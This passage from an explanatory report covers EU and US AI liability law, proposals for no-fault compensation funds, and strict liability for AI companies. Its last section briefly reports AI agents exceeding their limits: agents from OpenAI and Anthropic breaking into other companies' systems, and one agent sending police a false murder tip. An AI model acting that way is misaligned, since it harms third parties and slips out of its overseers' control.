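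The fund would pay the pedestrian only if the robot counted as high-risk. Otherwise, she would have to go to court. The AI Act's categories are not a very good guide to who needs such a fund. They include recruitment software, which rarely causes physical injury, and leave out most chatbots, which might cause psychological harm.

The author did not calculate a contribution or an injury rate. She called her design a starting point and wanted economists to study its feasibility and any unintended effects, especially on harm prevention. The fund could help with prevention by recovering money from careless companies, but it would then have to prove carelessness or a defect itself. Although it would have more money and experience than an injured pedestrian, the system would be just as opaque.

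### How the directive ended

Work on the AI Liability Directive stopped while Parliament and the national governments finished the AI Act. The Commission sent them an updated version of the directive in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*. That September, a study for Parliament recommended turning the proposal into a wider regulation on liability for software. Governments had never shown much interest in the directive, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people doubted that the EU needed it when the revised Product Liability Directive would cover software anyway.

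The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, that it would withdraw the proposal. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and left open whether it would make another proposal or try a different approach, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission approved the withdrawal at its meeting on 16 July and published the notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), in the Official Journal on 6 October.

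Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through Parliament, blamed industry lobbying for the withdrawal. He told IAPP that the AI Act was no substitute, because it aims to prevent harm, while liability rules apply after harm happens. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision.

The announcement also came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have played a part, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. The governments' indifference and the committee's opposition make the official reason believable, even if lobbying helped cause the disagreement.

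Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the directive left the meaning of fault to national law and let states keep rules more favourable to claimants. But fragmentation is a better argument for a stronger law than for withdrawal, which left the differences between 27 national systems in place. The Commission had warned in 2022 that those differences would grow if the EU did nothing.

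*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by Parliament's legal affairs committee, reached roughly that conclusion. It ranked four options. The first was strict liability for high-risk AI, ideally in a regulation, with a single operator who would be liable to the victim and manage the cost through insurance and prices. The second was a uniform fault rule for high-risk systems. Withdrawing the directive came third, and adopting it unchanged came last, because adoption would have led to as much fragmentation as withdrawal and made a better law harder to pass later. Parliament published the study on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission had approved the withdrawal.

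The argument resumed in 2026 after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. In a plenary debate on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. Virkkunen had made a similar argument about AI agents at a summit in Dublin the week before (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

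Voss's objection to relying on the AI Act applies here too, and the Commission had made the same point in 2022 in the directive's second recital.

### The law in December 2026

The main new EU law on compensation is therefore the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the company that wrote the delivery robot's obstacle software can be liable as well as the robot's maker. It also contains its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A robot that detects a pedestrian and keeps moving would probably meet that test. The pedestrian's claim against the maker would be considerably easier than under the 1985 directive.

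Bertolini is more critical, objecting that liability still depends on the product being unsafe and that manufacturers keep the development-risk defence. The directive also does little about the fleet company, whose liability for running the robot is still governed by national law.

People who lose only money cannot use the new directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

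The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A robot sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it injures somebody in 2027. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law, and not all of them were ready. Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December. An injured person normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, its courts can only interpret the existing one in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

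The new directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, but Article 8(5) allows member states to use existing sectoral compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims of defective products. These schemes would cover victims who go unpaid because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. They should preferably not depend on public revenue.

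A scheme of this kind could pay the pedestrian if the robot was defective and its maker had gone bankrupt, as a guarantee fund would. It could also pay when no company was liable, perhaps because the maker had used the development-risk defence. But Article 8(5) concerns damage from defective products, so it does not describe a full no-fault fund, and the pedestrian would not be covered if the robot had no defect.

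Compulsory motor insurance already applies to driverless cars on European roads because they are motor vehicles. But the EU's motor insurance rules generally exclude machines that cannot go faster than 14 kilometres an hour, so a delivery robot that travels at walking pace needs insurance only if national law requires it.

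## No-fault AI funds modelled on the US vaccine programme, 2013 to 2026

American legal writers were designing compensation funds for self-driving cars before the European Parliament considered robots in 2017. Some modelled their funds on the US vaccine programme, while others started from pensions or bank deposit insurance and proposed different rules about who pays and who may still sue.

### From self-driving cars to medicine

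In *Paving the Road Ahead*, Funkhouser (2013) argued that self-driving cars needed a new approach to product liability. The debate began before there was anyone to compensate, as Google's test cars had by then driven more than 300,000 miles without causing an accident.

In *Splitting the Bill*, Schroll (2015) expected people to give up their own cars and hire self-driving ones from shared fleets. She saw no clear reason to make riders, fleet companies or manufacturers alone bear the full cost of accidents, so her National Car Insurance Fund would tax all three. Congress would bar personal injury suits over accidents in which every car was self-driving. She modelled the fund on Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health schemes, and mentioned the vaccine law only in a footnote.

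*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) uses the vaccine programme as a template for a fund covering deaths and injuries in crashes of cars that need no human driver. As in the vaccine programme, victims would have to claim from the fund first, and could then accept its award or reject it and sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer. The federal road safety agency would run the fund, because a court would know little about such cars.

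Buyers and sellers would share a tax on each car, which Pearl roughly estimated at $270. The United States had about 35,000 fatal crashes a year, at an average cost of $1.4 million each, and 2.4 million injuries, which she priced at $7,000 each. If self-driving cars prevented 94% of them, she calculated, 1,050 fatal crashes and 72,000 injuries would remain. These would cost about $2 billion a year, which she divided among 7.4 million cars sold.

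But 6% of 35,000 is 2,100, and 6% of 2.4 million is 144,000, so Pearl's figures are half what her assumptions imply. The corrected tax is about $530, which is still a small part of the price of a car. The 94% figure is a bigger problem, because it is right only if software would prevent every crash now blamed on human error and cause no new ones.

Pearl also acknowledged that using a fund has drawbacks for claimants, who cannot force a company to hand over documents and usually get no public hearing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many victims' relatives sued instead of using a dedicated fund, partly to find out how the hijackers had got through airport security. Almost all of them settled, so they did not get a public trial either. The pedestrian with the broken hip might likewise want to know why the robot kept moving, and a no-fault fund could pay her without establishing the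 reason.

Brookings' *Navigating the future* (2025) again proposed a federal compensation fund for self-driving cars. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a rival scheme that manufacturers alone would finance.

By 2019 the argument had spread to AI in general. Yoshikawa stressed that AI can do harm through behaviour nobody programmed or anticipated, such as that of the trading algorithms involved in the sudden market crashes of 2010 and 2015. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) proposed "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that protect bank depositors and insurance customers when a financial firm fails. The AI industry would fund the AI schemes, which would compensate people whose claims fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm. This makes them closer to no-fault funds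 than to guarantee funds.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also change the test for carelessness. Under a formula that US courts use, leaving out a precaution is careless if the expected harm is greater than the cost of the precaution. They would add the social utility of AI to the cost side:

careless if: probability of harm × size of harm > cost of precaution + social utility

Suppose a better sensor costs €50 per robot and would prevent €70 of expected harm. Leaving it out is careless under the ordinary formula. If a court credits the robot with €30 of social utility, the right-hand side rises to €80 and the company is no longer at fault. The pedestrian would then lose a lawsuit she could have won, and would need the fund. (The addition is hard to justify in this case, since the robot would be just as useful with the sensor.)

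In 2021, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett presented the arrival of AI as a new argument for no-fault compensation in health care. Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, dated October 2025, proposed a programme modelled on the vaccine one. Most advocates of a fund think tort law fails the victims of AI, but Sie thinks it rightly gives a patient nothing if no doctor or company breached a duty to her, because its purpose is to redress wrongs. Sie would still compensate the patient, but through a separate programme, so that judges need not stretch tort law to help her.

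The same year Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposed a fund for harm from supervised AI trials. Four of the designs compare as follows:

| Proposal | Model | Harm covered | What the victim proves | Who pays | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroll | Social Security and Medicare | Injury and property damage in self-driving car accidents | The accident and the cost of the damage | Riders, fleet companies and manufacturers | Barred if every car involved drives itself |
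| Pearl | Vaccine programme | Injury and death in crashes of fully self-driving cars | The crash and the injury | Buyers and sellers of the cars | Allowed if the victim rejects the fund's award |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Financial guarantee schemes | Harm from AI that is unforeseeable or too complex to litigate | Grounds for an award | The AI industry | Allowed unless the victim accepts an award |
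| Tran | Vaccine programme | Harm from AI trials, or from systems approved through them | The harm, and that the AI system caused it | The state | Allowed; the fund complements strict liability |

Only Schroll would abolish a whole class of lawsuits, and she did not model her fund on the vaccine programme.

### Tran's fund for supervised trials

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which an authority relaxes some rules for selected firms. Britain's financial regulator launched the first in 2015, and the EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes. Firms in a sandbox usually remain liable for harm to other people. The state generally either does not address its own liability or, as in Utah, excludes it.

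Tran argues that this leaves victims worse off than usual. Suppose a city normally requires a human attendant to walk beside each delivery robot but waives the rule for a sandbox trial, and a robot in the trial hits a pedestrian. Without the waiver, she could cite the missing attendant as evidence of carelessness, but the company had permission to run the robot without one.

Tran's fund would pay her with public money. Tran gives four grounds for this, one of which is that the state helps to create the risk, because officials design and supervise the trial, set the benchmarks and may waive fines. Supervision alone cannot justify payment, since governments also license drivers and approve medicines without paying for all the harm that follows. The argument is stronger where the state has removed a protection the victim would otherwise have had, as with the attendant.

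Another argument for a no-fault fund is that fault is hard to prove. A claimant to the fund would have to show that she suffered harm and that the AI system caused it, but not which company was at fault or what was wrong with the software.

Tran also wants the fund to relieve small firms, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and calls it a form of innovation subsidy. A start-up may stay out of a trial if one unforeseen accident could bankrupt it. This is plausible, but Tran also cites the AI Act's fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, which a compensation fund would not affect.

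The last argument is public trust. People may accept experiments more readily if they know somebody will pay when one goes wrong, and firms may report problems more openly if they do not fear a punishing lawsuit. Tran presents no data for either effect. The vaccine programme is not an encouraging precedent for public acceptance, because nearly four decades of payments have not settled public doubts about vaccines.

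Tran also cites harms that such a fund could not easily compensate, including disinformation and damage to democratic institutions. A voter exposed to a lot of false news, for example, has no hospital bill to claim for. The proposal works best for injuries to particular people, and even for those Tran leaves each country to design its own institutions.

The sequel, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), considers harm that crosses borders. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might use a free American model to build a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The local company's liability would be fairly clear, but the American developer's would not.

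Tran compares two precedents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up no-fault schemes that paid for vaccine injuries even in countries with weak courts. Nuclear treaties make the operator of a power plant strictly liable and provide several layers of compensation. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance pays first, providing at least €700 million. Its government then provides at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million.

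This is harder to arrange for AI. A nuclear plant has one operator with substantial assets, while the company closest to an AI accident may be a start-up using another company's model. Countries with small AI industries may also refuse to help pay for accidents caused by American or Chinese systems.

Tran is more cautious about public money in the sequel. AI development is mostly commercial and does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does, so a state-backed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran finds state funding easiest to defend where the government is deeply involved, as in sandboxes, joint projects with companies, or its own use of AI. Tran suggests combining strict liability, pooled funds and international risk-sharing, but does not propose a particular scheme.

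### How far the vaccine analogy holds

Vaccines are easy to tax because they come in doses, and cars and delivery robots are also easy to count. Software is hard to count because one model can answer millions of questions a day, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has released it for free. A government could tax AI companies' revenue instead, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A free medical chatbot may injure many more people than a profitable system for writing advertisements.

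The vaccine programme's injury table works because the same vaccine can cause the same injury in many people, which lets researchers look for a pattern. AI has no comparable record of injuries, and an update may change how a system fails, though collisions like the pedestrian's hardly need a table.

A presumption of causation matters much more for medical AI. Suppose a hospital's system marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and a year later the patient learns that she has cancer. Even a no-fault fund would require her to prove causation by showing that the tumour was visible on the scan, that the radiologist would have caught it without the system's advice, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Without a presumption like the one in the vaccine table, the fund could reject most such claims, just as the separate US programme for COVID-19 vaccines has rejected most of its own.

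A well-documented supply crisis led to the vaccine programme. By 1984, according to Tran, only one US company still made the DTP vaccine. AI has had no such crisis. Tran concedes that liability rules "have not yet demonstrably impeded innovation" in AI, or produced urgent cases that require reform, but recommends acting before they do. Pearl likewise saw no emergency in the car industry like the one airlines faced in 2001, so she wanted a tax on cars rather than public money. Johnson's *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) went further and argued that fears of mass litigation did not justify blocking injury suits over self-driving cars.

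Acting early is reasonable if the scheme is cheap and easy to reverse. The case for acting early is weaker if the scheme takes away people's right to sue, because they would lose it now to prevent a shortage that may never happen.

Another difference is that some vaccine injuries are side effects the manufacturer cannot prevent, however careful it is, so protecting it from lawsuits does little to make them more common. An AI company can often reduce harm by testing for longer, adding a sensor or keeping a system out of places it handles badly. It has less reason to do these things if it no longer pays for the harm.

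### Keeping firms careful

Erdélyi and Erdélyi share the insurers' worry about moral hazard. To see why, suppose ten robot companies of equal size share the cost of a fund equally. One of them could spend €1 million on better brakes and prevent ten injuries that would cost €200,000 each. Under strict liability, the company would save €2 million, so the brakes would be worth buying. Under the fund, all ten companies would share that saving, so the company would spend €1 million to save €200,000 and would probably keep the old brakes.

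Schroll proposes raising the tax on manufacturers and fleets with more accidents than average, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want contributions to reflect risk. If the levy exactly tracked the claims against each company, the company in the example would save the full €2 million.

In practice the levy could not follow claims so closely, especially for small companies. If one robot in 100,000 injures somebody each year, a company's 2,000 robots will injure one person every 50 years on average. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence that its robots are safe, and the fund would have to inspect them or judge their design. The vaccine programme offers no model for this, because its tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record.

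A fund could also pay the victim and then recover the money from a careless company, as the scholar who proposed a European fund in 2024 suggested. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that recovering the money brings back the slow and expensive inquiry that no-fault schemes are meant to avoid. If the fund pays the pedestrian first, she does not have to wait for the inquiry. The inquiry would still cost money, so a fund would probably pursue only large or repeated losses.

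Tran adds that a fund would collect claims data that could show regulators and developers which systems keep injuring people. If the fund published the figures by company, customers and insurers could use them too. But the data only helps if somebody acts on it, and a company with few competitors may not lose many customers.

Tran also argues that deterrence and compensation are separate goals, so a state can punish carelessness by other means while a fund pays the victims. That is generally true, but it is harder to rely on in sandboxes, where authorities may waive the fines for carelessness. Keeping companies strictly liable alongside the fund, as Tran proposes, would preserve some deterrence.

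### Strict liability in the US debate of 2026

In 2026 American attention turned to making AI companies pay directly. In July it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and later disclosed that other services had been breached too. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies, and the law had no clear answer on who was liable, according to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

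In October Anthropic revealed that another of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither action did much damage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the White House had ordered leading AI companies to disclose such incidents and help the affected organisations repair any harm. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration generally preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubted existing law covered rogue agents and members of Congress were drafting bills.

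Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued that strict liability should cover advanced AI. US law already applies it to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting with dynamite. A victim might then claim the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it, and a jury would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical harm. The agents in these incidents mostly took data or misused accounts, so a state legislature might have to extend the rule.

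Unlike a shared fund, strict liability would charge the whole loss to the company responsible, which in the brake example is enough to make the brakes worth buying. It would also need no levy, injury table or new agency, and it could cover a hacked company's losses, whereas Pearl's fund would pay only for injuries and deaths. But Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back freely available models, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

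A fund would be more useful when there is nobody to sue. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agent had caused the breach. If the agent had belonged to an anonymous user running a free model at home, strict liability might have given Hugging Face a right to compensation but nobody to claim it from. A fund could also pay people whose defendant is bankrupt or whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit.

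Legislators could combine the two by having a fund pay the pedestrian quickly and then claim the money back from the robot's operator. If the operator were strictly liable, the fund would have to prove only that the robot had injured her, and would avoid most of the expensive inquiry that worries Erdélyi and Erdélyi.
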